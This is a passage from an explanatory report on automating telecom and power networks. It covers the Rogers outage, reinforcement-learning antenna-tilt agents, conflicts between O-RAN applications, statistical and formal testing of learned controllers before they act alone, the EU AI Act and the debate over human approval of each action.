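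The filter had controlled which routes passed between two routing systems. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) exchanges routes between separate networks, so its tables cover the whole internet. Open Shortest Path First (OSPF) exchanges routes among the routers inside one network. With the filter gone, the distribution routers copied full BGP tables into OSPF and flooded the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing power. By 4:58 the core had stopped carrying traffic. A cap on the number of routes each core router accepted could have prevented the crash, but Rogers had not set one.

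Mobile and fixed services shared the core, so both failed together. The management network, which engineers used to reach the routers remotely, depended on the same core and failed too. Staff had to travel to the equipment, and many could not phone one another until Rogers sent them SIM cards from rival companies. The engineers had also made several changes that night, and without the error logs they first suspected the core routers. They took about 14 hours to trace the flood to the distribution routers.

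Rogers' radio masts kept transmitting after its core network failed, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to a working network to call 9-1-1.

Rogers brought customers back gradually because it had learned from an outage in April 2021 that millions of phones registering at once could overload the network. Tomé, Strickx and Zhang (2022), in *Cloudflare’s view of the Rogers Communications outage in Canada*, saw traffic begin to return at about 9 p.m. Eastern time, and restoration continued until the next morning. Rogers then capped the routes, built a separate management network and began to split the mobile core from the fixed one, at a planned cost of $261 million. In *Telecom* (2024), a letter to the company, the CRTC concludes that Rogers's measures have addressed the cause.

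### A risk score that counted past successes

Rogers used an algorithm to rate the risk of each network change. It rated the first change in the series high, later ones medium and the one that caused the outage low, because earlier successes reduced the risk rating. The low rating meant the change could go ahead without extra scrutiny, senior approval or laboratory tests. Xona Partners considers that a change of this kind should always be rated high-risk. The algorithm did not control the network, and nothing in the published review, which does not give the formula, suggests that it used machine learning.

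Five successes would be weak evidence even if all the phases had been alike. If each phase had a 45 per cent chance of failing, five in a row would still succeed about one time in 20. Rogers would have needed about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 per cent.

The phases also involved different kinds of work. Suppose an engineer had thought at the outset that deleting the filter had a one in ten chance of crashing the core. If none of the first five phases deleted such a filter, they would have succeeded whether or not the deletion was dangerous. Under Bayes' rule, their success should not have changed the engineer's estimate, which should still have been one in ten before the sixth phase. The earlier successes did suggest that staff could carry out their instructions correctly, but carrying out the instruction on 8 July caused the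 outage.

Past success also doesn't affect how much damage a failure would do. A better score would therefore depend on which systems the change affects and how many customers rely on them, and would count only past successes with the same kind of change. Rogers has replaced its algorithm with one that would have rated the deletion high-risk. Xona Partners warns that the new version is complex and that its quality will become clear only with use.

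Operators can place the same undeserved trust in a learned controller. Months of good decisions on a healthy network are little evidence of how it would act when half the masts lose power.

### What an antenna agent sees and sets

The Rogers outage began in the core network, but according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, operators' top priority for automation is the radio network. Researchers have used learned controllers to adjust settings such as antenna tilt. Each antenna serves an area called a cell. Tilting the antenna further down strengthens the signal nearby and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but can leave gaps in coverage at the cell's edges. The best angle for one antenna therefore depends on the angles of its neighbours.

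*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the equipment maker Ericsson that has one agent per cell, with all agents sharing a policy. Each agent observes its antenna's height, tilt and frequency, the distance to nearby masts, and measures of coverage, interference and congestion, including congestion in neighbouring cells. Each agent can tilt its antenna up or down by one degree or leave it alone, and these small steps limit the damage from a wrong decision.

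The reward is 1,000 times the relative change in

M = 1 + 0.5·(G + Gₙ − C − Cₙ),

where G is the share of the cell's traffic with good coverage and quality, C is its congestion rate, and Gₙ and Cₙ are the averages for its neighbours. Suppose a change raises G from 0.60 to 0.66 but lowers Gₙ from 0.70 to 0.62, while both congestion rates stay at 0.10. M then falls from 1.55 to 1.54, and the reward is about −6. An agent that ignored its neighbours would have counted the same change as a gain.

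Mendo and colleagues trained the agents in a simulator and tested them on 300 episodes in a larger simulated network. After 20 steps, good traffic had risen by an average of 31.6 per cent with these agents, compared with 27.6 per cent with agents that had no information about their neighbours and 16.3 per cent with rules written by experts. With agents that kept learning during the test, the gain reached 34.0 per cent after 14 steps, then fell to 32.4 per cent as signal quality declined. An operator would therefore need a rule for when to stop the learning.

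### Trials on live networks

Ericsson's *AI* reports two live trials. In Málaga, agents adjusted 127 of the 267 cells in one area of the Spanish operator MásMóvil's network. They made eight rounds of changes in five weeks, and nobody filtered their decisions. Download speeds in busy hours rose by 12 per cent and congestion fell almost to zero. In Switzerland, Swisscom used reinforcement learning to cut transmission power by 20 per cent while speeds rose by 5.5 per cent. Swisscom took the power settings entirely from a digital twin and applied them to the network.

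A larger trial in Japan in early 2026 covered about 2,800 cells and used software that managed interference rather than tilt. TelecomTV's *Ericsson and KDDI succeed in AI uplink optimisation field trial* reports that upload speeds rose by an average of 9.6 per cent on 4G and 3.1 per cent on 5G.

It is less clear how much autonomy operators buy. Ericsson lists its current tilt application as AI-enabled but not "closed loop", which suggests that the application does not apply the changes itself, but another Ericsson page describes the same product as adjusting tilt automatically.

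None of these trials reports what happened when a mast failed. The closest evidence comes from a storm in January 2026, when more than a million American customers lost power. Fierce Network reports that T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep people connected. To measure the benefit, T-Mobile would have to estimate how many customers would have lost service without those changes.

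### Staying close to a trusted policy

An agent that experiments on a live network can leave customers without a signal. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained instead on records of a trusted policy, such as the written rules an operator already uses. The agent may depart from that policy only where there are enough records to judge the alternatives.

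Suppose in one state the trusted policy tilts down 20 per cent of the time, makes no change 50 per cent and tilts up 30 per cent. The records contain four examples of tilting down, 200 of no change and 150 of tilting up, and the safety threshold is 100 examples. The training rule keeps the 20 per cent for tilting down, because four examples are too few to judge it. It moves the other 80 per cent to either no change or tilting up, whichever has the higher estimated value.

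In a simulation with 21 cells, this method closed 87 per cent of the gap between the written rules and the best policy the researchers found. It also improved the average of the worst 5 per cent of runs. But performance in the worst cell varied erratically with the threshold. Vannella and colleagues suggest that the written rules nearly always made the same choice in a given state, so the records contained few examples of other choices. Luo's team had the same problem with records from cooling plants.

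The method has two weaknesses. First, the rule shapes the agent's value estimates during training, but the finished agent picks actions at random with probabilities based on those estimates, so it can still take rarely tried actions. Second, the printed formula for counting similar records adds up the distances to them, which would make an unfamiliar state appear better known than a familiar one, though this may be a misprint. A runtime shield could help with both. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) describes one that continuously compares the agent with safe baselines and decides which tilt changes reach the network.

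### When applications undo each other's work

A safe tilt agent may still share its network with other controllers. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, writes standards that let operators run control applications from different companies on the same radio network. Those called xApps act within 10 milliseconds to a second, and those called rApps act more slowly. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes the alliance's three types of conflict between applications.

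| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications set the same parameter | One raises a cell's power and the other lowers it |
| Indirect | They set different parameters with a known shared effect | One changes the tilt, the other the handover settings, and both move the cell's boundary |
| Implicit | They set different parameters, and nobody can observe the link between them | Improving service for one group of users unexpectedly disrupts another application's attempt to reduce handovers |

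Researchers use these terms differently. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, complain that some studies label indirect conflicts as implicit. In their account, an implicit conflict becomes indirect once someone discovers the link.

An energy saver and a load balancer can easily undo each other's changes. Suppose cells A and B can each serve 100 users, and A has 80 while B has 20. The energy saver switches off any cell with fewer than 30 users if its neighbour has room for them. It moves B's users to A, which now has 100, and switches B off. The load balancer acts when a cell has more than 90 users, so it switches B back on and moves users there until A is down to 80. Both cells are back where they started, so the energy saver switches B off again.

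If each round takes a minute, the two applications force users to change cells a total of 2,400 times an hour, even though each follows its own rule perfectly. This is a direct conflict, since both decide whether B is on. A small change to the energy saver would keep B on and end the conflict: it would switch a cell off only if the neighbour would then have 90 users or fewer. Two learned applications would be harder to fix this way, and if their makers had trained them separately, neither would have been exposed to the other's actions during training. Fixed automation can interact just as badly, as AWS's health checks and network settings did.

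Brach del Prever and colleagues measured a similar conflict on a testbed. One application maximised data speed and the other saved energy by using less of the radio spectrum. When both ran, the allocation swung back and forth. Speed fell to about half of what the first application achieved alone, while spectrum use rose above its level when the second ran alone. In other experiments, even two applications with similar goals reduced users' speeds by 16 per cent. The researchers also warn that one application might hand users to a cell just as another switches it off.

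### Detecting and resolving conflicts

Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, ran two kinds of application on a real 5G cell with five phones. One divided the cell's capacity among three groups of users, and the other guaranteed 40 per cent of the cell to one phone in each group. In 17 minutes their detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit episodes of conflict. Conflict was certain because the guarantees added up to 120 per cent, so the counts show that the detector works but not how common conflicts are. In the busier of two periods they analysed, groups exceeded their supposed maximum in 39 per cent of readings, so a safety limit of that kind would not have held.

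Conflicts between applications are easy to detect when engineers know which parameters affect which results. Wadud and colleagues' written rules identified every conflict in a simulated model within half a millisecond. *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) uses this kind of knowledge to detect indirect conflicts before the applications act, then resolves them by priority, which is simple but leaves the losing application's goal unmet.

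In a simulation in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), an energy-saving application cut a cell's power, and data speed dropped below its agreed minimum. Users had poor service for ten seconds before the conflict-management software confirmed a conflict and chose an intermediate power level that satisfied both the energy-saving application and the application it conflicted with.

Some recent methods deliberately wait before intervening, because many conflicts resolve on their own. The method in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) deferred action in 66.8 per cent of simulated episodes, intervened in 19.8 per cent and tolerated the conflict in the rest. The average benefit per intervention was 3.9 times as high as when the software always intervened. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026)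 reports 30 per cent fewer unnecessary interventions with a similar approach. Waiting would not help with the energy saver and load balancer above, because their conflict lasts as long as the number of users stays the same.

Operators can also look for conflicts before installing applications. PACIFISTA tests each application in a sandbox and predicts from the results which combinations will clash and how badly. Training applications together can teach them to cooperate, but Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that competing companies may not coordinate their training. These studies measured speed, energy use and the number of conflicts. None tested whether the applications would spread overload to neighbouring cells after a cell failed.

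### What Level 4 means

TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, rates autonomy from Level 0 (manual operation) to Level 5 (full autonomy). At Level 4, the software monitors the network, analyses problems, decides what to do and acts, while people still help to set the goals (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). A Level 4 rating applies to one task in one part of a network. The Australian operator NBN Co earned one in June 2026 for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals. Denmark's TDC NET was the first operator to earn the rating, with software that saves about 5 per cent of the energy needed per gigabyte, according to Converge Digest.

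By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators. Whole networks are less advanced. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, published in March 2026, 21 per cent put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. Fierce Network also cites an Accenture study that placed 79 per cent of operators at Level 0 or 1.

Part of the disagreement may arise because operators assign their own level, using a TM Forum tool that the consultancy Bain calls a "self-assessment". Since June 2025 they have been able to have the result audited, according to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025), but certified evaluators from member companies prepare the submission. TM Forum has found the tool too subjective and is revising it.

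A level measures how much of a task the software does, but it doesn't measure how far a mistake would spread. NBN Co's validation covers the "standard operational flow", and people still handle the exceptions. Telecoms Tech News cites research on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from that work. Those reviewers need a way to reach the equipment when the network is down, which Rogers' engineers did not have.

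## How operators test a controller before letting it act alone

Before an operator lets a learned controller act alone, it needs evidence of how the controller will behave in rare conditions. Operators usually gather this evidence in stages, starting where a mistake can do no harm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out part of the sequence for AI used in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other American agencies and agencies from six other countries. They advise starting with systems built for testing, then moving to more realistic ones that include real hardware, and only then testing in production.

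### From old records to wider control

The full sequence usually has seven steps.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who could sign off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Poor forecasts, impossible actions, crashes when readings are missing | What would have followed a different decision | Development team |
| Simulation | Harmful sequences of actions, failures in rare conditions | Anything the simulator leaves out | Network planners who did not build the controller |
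| Real hardware connected to a simulator | Delays, incompatible messages, wrong device settings | Interactions among more devices than a laboratory can hold | Protection and control engineers |
| Shadow mode | Bad live data, software outages, disagreements with operators | The system's response to the controller's actions | Control-room manager |
| Advisory mode | Advice that is late, unclear or wrong | How the controller performs when nobody filters its decisions | Control-room manager and safety staff |
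| Limited autonomous mode | Real feedback from a small part of the system | Problems that appear only at a larger scale | Senior management |
| Wider scope | Interactions with other controllers, customers and markets | Disturbances that have not happened yet | Senior management, at each extension |

The last column shows one sensible way to divide responsibility, but no law prescribes it. CISA wants senior leaders, engineers and cybersecurity teams to help govern AI, but lets companies decide who approves each step.

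Past data is more useful for testing forecasts than for testing actions. An operator can compare last year's demand forecasts with the demand that followed. But if a switching agent would have opened a different line from the one the operators opened, the records can't show what would have happened next. A simulator can estimate this, within the limits of its model. For example, an agent trained and tested only on DC power flow has never been tested on a voltage problem, because DC power flow assumes that voltage magnitudes are fixed.

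In a hardware test, engineers connect a real device, such as a protection relay, to a simulator that runs at the speed of the real grid. The simulator calculates the voltages and currents the device would measure and feeds them to it. If the device trips, the simulator opens the corresponding line and calculates what happens next. The test can expose a relay that trips earlier than documented, as some equipment did in Spain. It also measures delay, which can make an otherwise stable voltage controller unstable. CISA says software copies of industrial controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects don't matter.

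### Why a clean record in shadow mode can mislead

A controller in shadow mode only ever observes states that somebody else's decisions produced, so its own mistakes cannot build up.

The earlier voltage-control example shows how much shadow testing can miss. Suppose a gentle controller is in charge and halves the voltage error, measured in percentage points, every second. A new controller runs in shadow mode and proposes corrections two and a half times as large as the error.

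| Second | Error with the gentle controller in charge | Change the new controller proposes | Error if the new controller were in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −10 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | −5 | −6 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.25 | −13.5 |

In the shadow log, every correction the new controller proposes is in the right direction and gets smaller as the error does. But if the controller were running the same grid, it would make each error larger than the last.

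Engineers can learn more from the log by simulating what each proposal would have done and how the controller would have acted next. This would catch the fault in the example. But the result again depends on the simulator, which may leave out how people react. The log doesn't show how energy traders, for instance, would have responded to the proposed orders, because those orders were never sent.

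In advisory mode, some of the controller's decisions reach the system, but only after a person approves them. If a controller makes ten dangerous recommendations in a year and staff reject nine, the record of what happened on the grid contains only one. An operator that wants to let the controller act alone should examine the rejected recommendations at least as closely as the accepted ones. It also needs enough of both, and Swissgrid's advisory tool was used too little to provide them.

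Limited autonomous mode is the first real test of feedback. Google restricted its cooling software to a narrow range of settings, and Zhan's group began with four cooling units in each room. Starting small limits the damage, but it can also make the controller look better than it is, because the other six or seven units can compensate if it runs its four badly. Once it controls every unit, that backup is gone. Each extension is therefore a new test with its own risks, and success on a smaller scale is only partial evidence that the controller will work on a larger one.

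### How much a quiet year proves

Suppose a controller has made n decisions without a dangerous one, and each decision independently has the same chance p of being dangerous. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a controller makes n decisions without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is often called the rule of three. After 3,000 decisions without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

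A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. To show that it takes fewer than one dangerous action in ten years, an operator has to bound its failure rate at one in 1,051,200 decisions. That requires about 3.15 million decisions without a dangerous action, or 30 years' worth. A controller that acts every second also needs 30 years' worth, because it makes decisions 300 times as fast but its failure rate per decision has to be 300 times lower. After T years without a dangerous action, the upper bound is 3/T dangerous actions a year, whatever the interval between decisions.

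A single dangerous action during the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so the same demonstration would take 47 years. Retraining the controller also weakens the old evidence, because the new version may behave differently. Thirty copies at thirty sites could provide 30 years' worth of evidence in one year, but only if their failures were independent. Copies of one neural network share the same weaknesses, and one storm can hit all the sites at once.

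Even a single controller's decisions are probably not independent. On a calm night, a grid barely changes from one five-minute step to the next, so a hundred decisions may provide little more evidence than one. It makes more sense to count disturbances. If a region has four serious disturbances a year and the controller handles them all correctly for two years, its record covers only eight. The exact 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31 per cent. A controller that mishandled nearly a third of serious disturbances would still have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect two-year record.

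### Testing for bad days

Operators can shorten the wait by simulating disturbances. If a controller handles 3,000 simulated disturbances without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate falls to 0.1 per cent per disturbance. At four disturbances a year, that means an average of at most one failure every 250 years. The calculation assumes that the simulator is accurate, that the simulated disturbances occur in the same proportions as real ones, and that the controller never fails on a calm day.

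Testers often choose severe scenarios on purpose, which breaks the assumption about proportions. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester makes rare conditions more common in the simulation, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate:

p̂ = (1/n)·Σ F(x)·P(x)/Q(x),

where p̂ is the estimated failure rate, F(x) is 1 if the controller fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the real probability of the scenario and Q(x) is its probability in the test.

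Suppose three particular lines fail together in one five-minute period out of 100,000, and the controller mishandles a fifth of these cases. Its failure rate is then two in a million. Ordinary simulation would take 500,000 runs, on average, to produce one failure. If the tester instead makes the triple outage happen in half of 1,000 runs, about 100 will fail. Each failure is weighted by the outage's real probability divided by its probability in the test, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 100 × 0.00002/1,000, or two in a million.

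This method needs far less simulation, but its estimate is only as accurate as the assumed probability of the triple outage, and running more simulations would not correct an error in that assumption. If a storm can bring down all three lines but the tester has treated their failures as independent, the true probability might be ten times higher, and so might the controller's failure rate.

The tester can also concentrate on the wrong danger. Suppose the controller also fails when one sensor sticks on a calm night, which happens in one period out of 100,000. This adds ten failures per million periods, five times as many as the triple outages cause. But the 500 runs under ordinary conditions have only a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a night, so the tester would probably report two failures per million periods, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

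A search for worst cases, like the ones Microsoft runs on its network, may find a failure that nobody thought to sample, but it does not estimate how often that failure will occur. Failure rates also do not measure the size of the resulting blackouts. When losses are heavy-tailed, one failure in 250 years could matter more than many small ones.

### Checking every input at once

Formal verification, the method behind Canopy's certificate for internet senders, checks a whole range of inputs at once. The range it calculates can become too wide, for example in a network with two hidden units.

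Let e be the voltage error, between 0 and 2 points above target. The network calculates

h₁ = max(0, e), h₂ = max(0, e − 1), y = 2h₁ − 2h₂,

where y is the reactive power the controller absorbs, in Mvar. The output rises from 0 to 2 as the error goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 2. Suppose the operator wants proof that it never goes below 0 or above 3.

The simplest method finds the range of each hidden unit and combines the ranges. Over the whole input range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. This gives a lowest output of 2 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and a highest of 2 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 4. The controller can't produce either output, because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same error and cannot take those values together. The calculated range is three times as wide as the true one, so the proof fails even though the controller is safe.

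Splitting the input range into smaller pieces tightens the result.

| Voltage error | h₁ | h₂ | Calculated output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 4 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

The three smaller pieces cover every error from 0 to 2, and all their outputs lie between 0 and 3, so the controller passes.

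The number of pieces to check grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs gives about a million combinations, and a grid controller may have hundreds of inputs. Better methods account for how hidden units depend on one another, or split ranges only where the bound on the output is too loose. Mixed-integer programming can find the exact worst case, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units.

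Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) applied mixed-integer programming to grids in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*. They trained neural networks to predict the cheapest settings for power stations, then used the program to calculate the largest amount by which those predictions could break a limit. The test grids had up to 300 buses, against 20,000 in the model that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used with PacifiCorp's data. The calculated worst violations were up to ten times as large as the worst found by conventional testing. Part of such a gap can come from real failures that testing missed, and part from an overestimate if the program stops before it finishes. The worst predictions lay at the edges of the range the networks had trained on, and training on a wider range reduced the violations. Researchers have since worked on faster methods for larger grids.

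These networks choose generator settings for a single moment and do not respond to a cascade. To verify a controller that acts repeatedly, engineers would also have to account for how the grid responds to each action. The Lyapunov proofs for voltage control do this for a simplified grid. Engineers would also have to choose the right limits, including an upper limit on voltage.

### What the law requires

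Grid companies already have binding duties that apply whether a person or a program chooses the action. The N-1 rule is law in the EU. In North America, NERC develops and enforces mandatory reliability standards (Robb, 2026).

One of those standards, CIP-010, requires companies to control changes to important computer systems. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can update an AI model, and so change the recommendation that an operator sees, without touching the configuration that the company records under the standard. The company may then be relying on a version it never tested. This would also undermine the statistics above, because the count of clean decisions should restart with each new version. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy that sells help with such problems.

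The EU's AI Act will add duties specific to AI. It classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the systems are accurate and robust. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the delay to the need to have standards and support ready first. AI built into products covered by EU product-safety law has until 2 August 2028, but the law firm DLA Piper lists stand-alone systems for critical infrastructure under the December 2027 date.

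The same amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now means a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. Software used solely to optimise performance or automate a task, with no bearing on safety, does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A load-shedding agent for voltage emergencies would probably be a safety component, but a cooling controller that only saves energy probably would not, unless overheating could, for instance, cut off an emergency phone service. The provider defines the system's purpose, but calling a controller an "optimiser" would not exempt it if its failure could hurt people.

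A system already in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An operator could install a controller in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without meeting those rules. The amendments do not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

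The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Simulation and laboratory work are therefore exempt, but a limited autonomous trial on a live grid is not. It is less clear whether shadow mode is exempt, because the controller uses live data but changes nothing.

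Operators might also dispute what counts as a "serious incident". The definition includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and they could argue that a blackout does not qualify because they usually restore power within a day or so. A blackout would still qualify if it caused a death or serious damage to property.

National authorities will enforce these rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, but Shumaker's *EU AI Act* notes an exception for critical infrastructure. A national regulator would therefore supervise a language-model agent that served as a safety component for a power grid.

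### What agencies advise

CISA and its partners state that their guidance is entirely voluntary. NERC's guidance on AI in real-time operations is also advisory, because it is a white paper and not a reliability standard.

The joint guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It also recommends setting thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system, and expanding existing emergency procedures to cover bypassing or replacing the AI. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose signs that their AI can act wrongly, and should let the operator switch AI features off. Logs should distinguish the AI from people and other machines, which would have helped settle who decided what in disputes like the one over Kiro.

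The guidance is less specific about testing. The agencies say a system should move into production only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere, but they give no number of scenarios, length of trial or acceptable failure rate. Operators must therefore decide for themselves whether eight disturbances handled without failure are enough. The agencies also warn that current technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

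### Whether a person should approve each action

One argument for having a person approve each action is accountability. Bessa, who coordinates the AI4REALNET project, writes in *AINETUS* that humans remain accountable while AI supplies recommendations. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes machine learning as support for the operators of the Texas grid, who make the decisions. CISA adds that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Regular involvement also keeps operators in practice for when they have to run the system without AI.

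The argument for letting software act alone is that people can be too slow. When data centres suddenly drop off the grid, operators have "little or no room for real-time responses", according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional overseer of the American grid. A person would not have time to read a proposal and approve it, though the letter does not recommend learned controllers. Bessa also notes that conventional control-room tools can be too slow for some decisions, such as rerouting power, and his project is developing autonomous AI alongside its advisory tools.

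Operators already let fixed automation, such as a relay that clears short circuits, act without approval because engineers chose its settings in advance and can predict what it will do. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can predict a learned controller's behaviour well enough to let it act without approval too.

The answer also depends on what waiting costs. Review reduces the expected loss if

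r·p·H > D,

where p is the chance that a proposed action is harmful, r is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, H is the loss from one of them, and D is the expected loss from the delay. Suppose one proposal in 100 would black out 1,000 MW and the reviewer catches 70 per cent of these. Review then saves an average of 7 MW per proposal. If two minutes of waiting carries a 2 per cent chance of losing 200 MW, the delay costs 4 MW and review is worthwhile. In a voltage emergency, where the same wait might carry a 50 per cent chance, it costs 100 MW and is not.

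The value of r is uncertain and may fall as reviewers come to trust the controller. CISA warns that relying on AI can make operators miss what the AI misses.

One compromise is to call a person only when the controller seems likely to fail. Bessa's platform includes software designed to predict such failures. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and the predictor catches 95 per cent of those but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe decisions. A controller acting every five minutes would then produce about ten true alarms a year and about 1,050 false ones. Operators would get roughly three alarms a day, and fewer than one in 100 would be real. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones, because false alarms distract people and can lead to further mistakes.

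The AI Act will require that people can oversee, override and stop a high-risk system, but not that they approve every action, so it does not settle the dispute. An operator could use a stop button to halt a controller that is slowly overheating a server room, but could not press it in time to prevent one from disconnecting a power station in 50 milliseconds.

People can approve the fastest tasks in advance. An operator expecting a storm could allow a controller to cut up to 100 MW at five named substations during the next six hours, but only while the local voltage is below 90 per cent of normal. Ordinary code outside the neural network would enforce those limits. The operator would need to know that the grid could survive the worst choice the limits allowed, but would not need to predict which customers the controller would disconnect.
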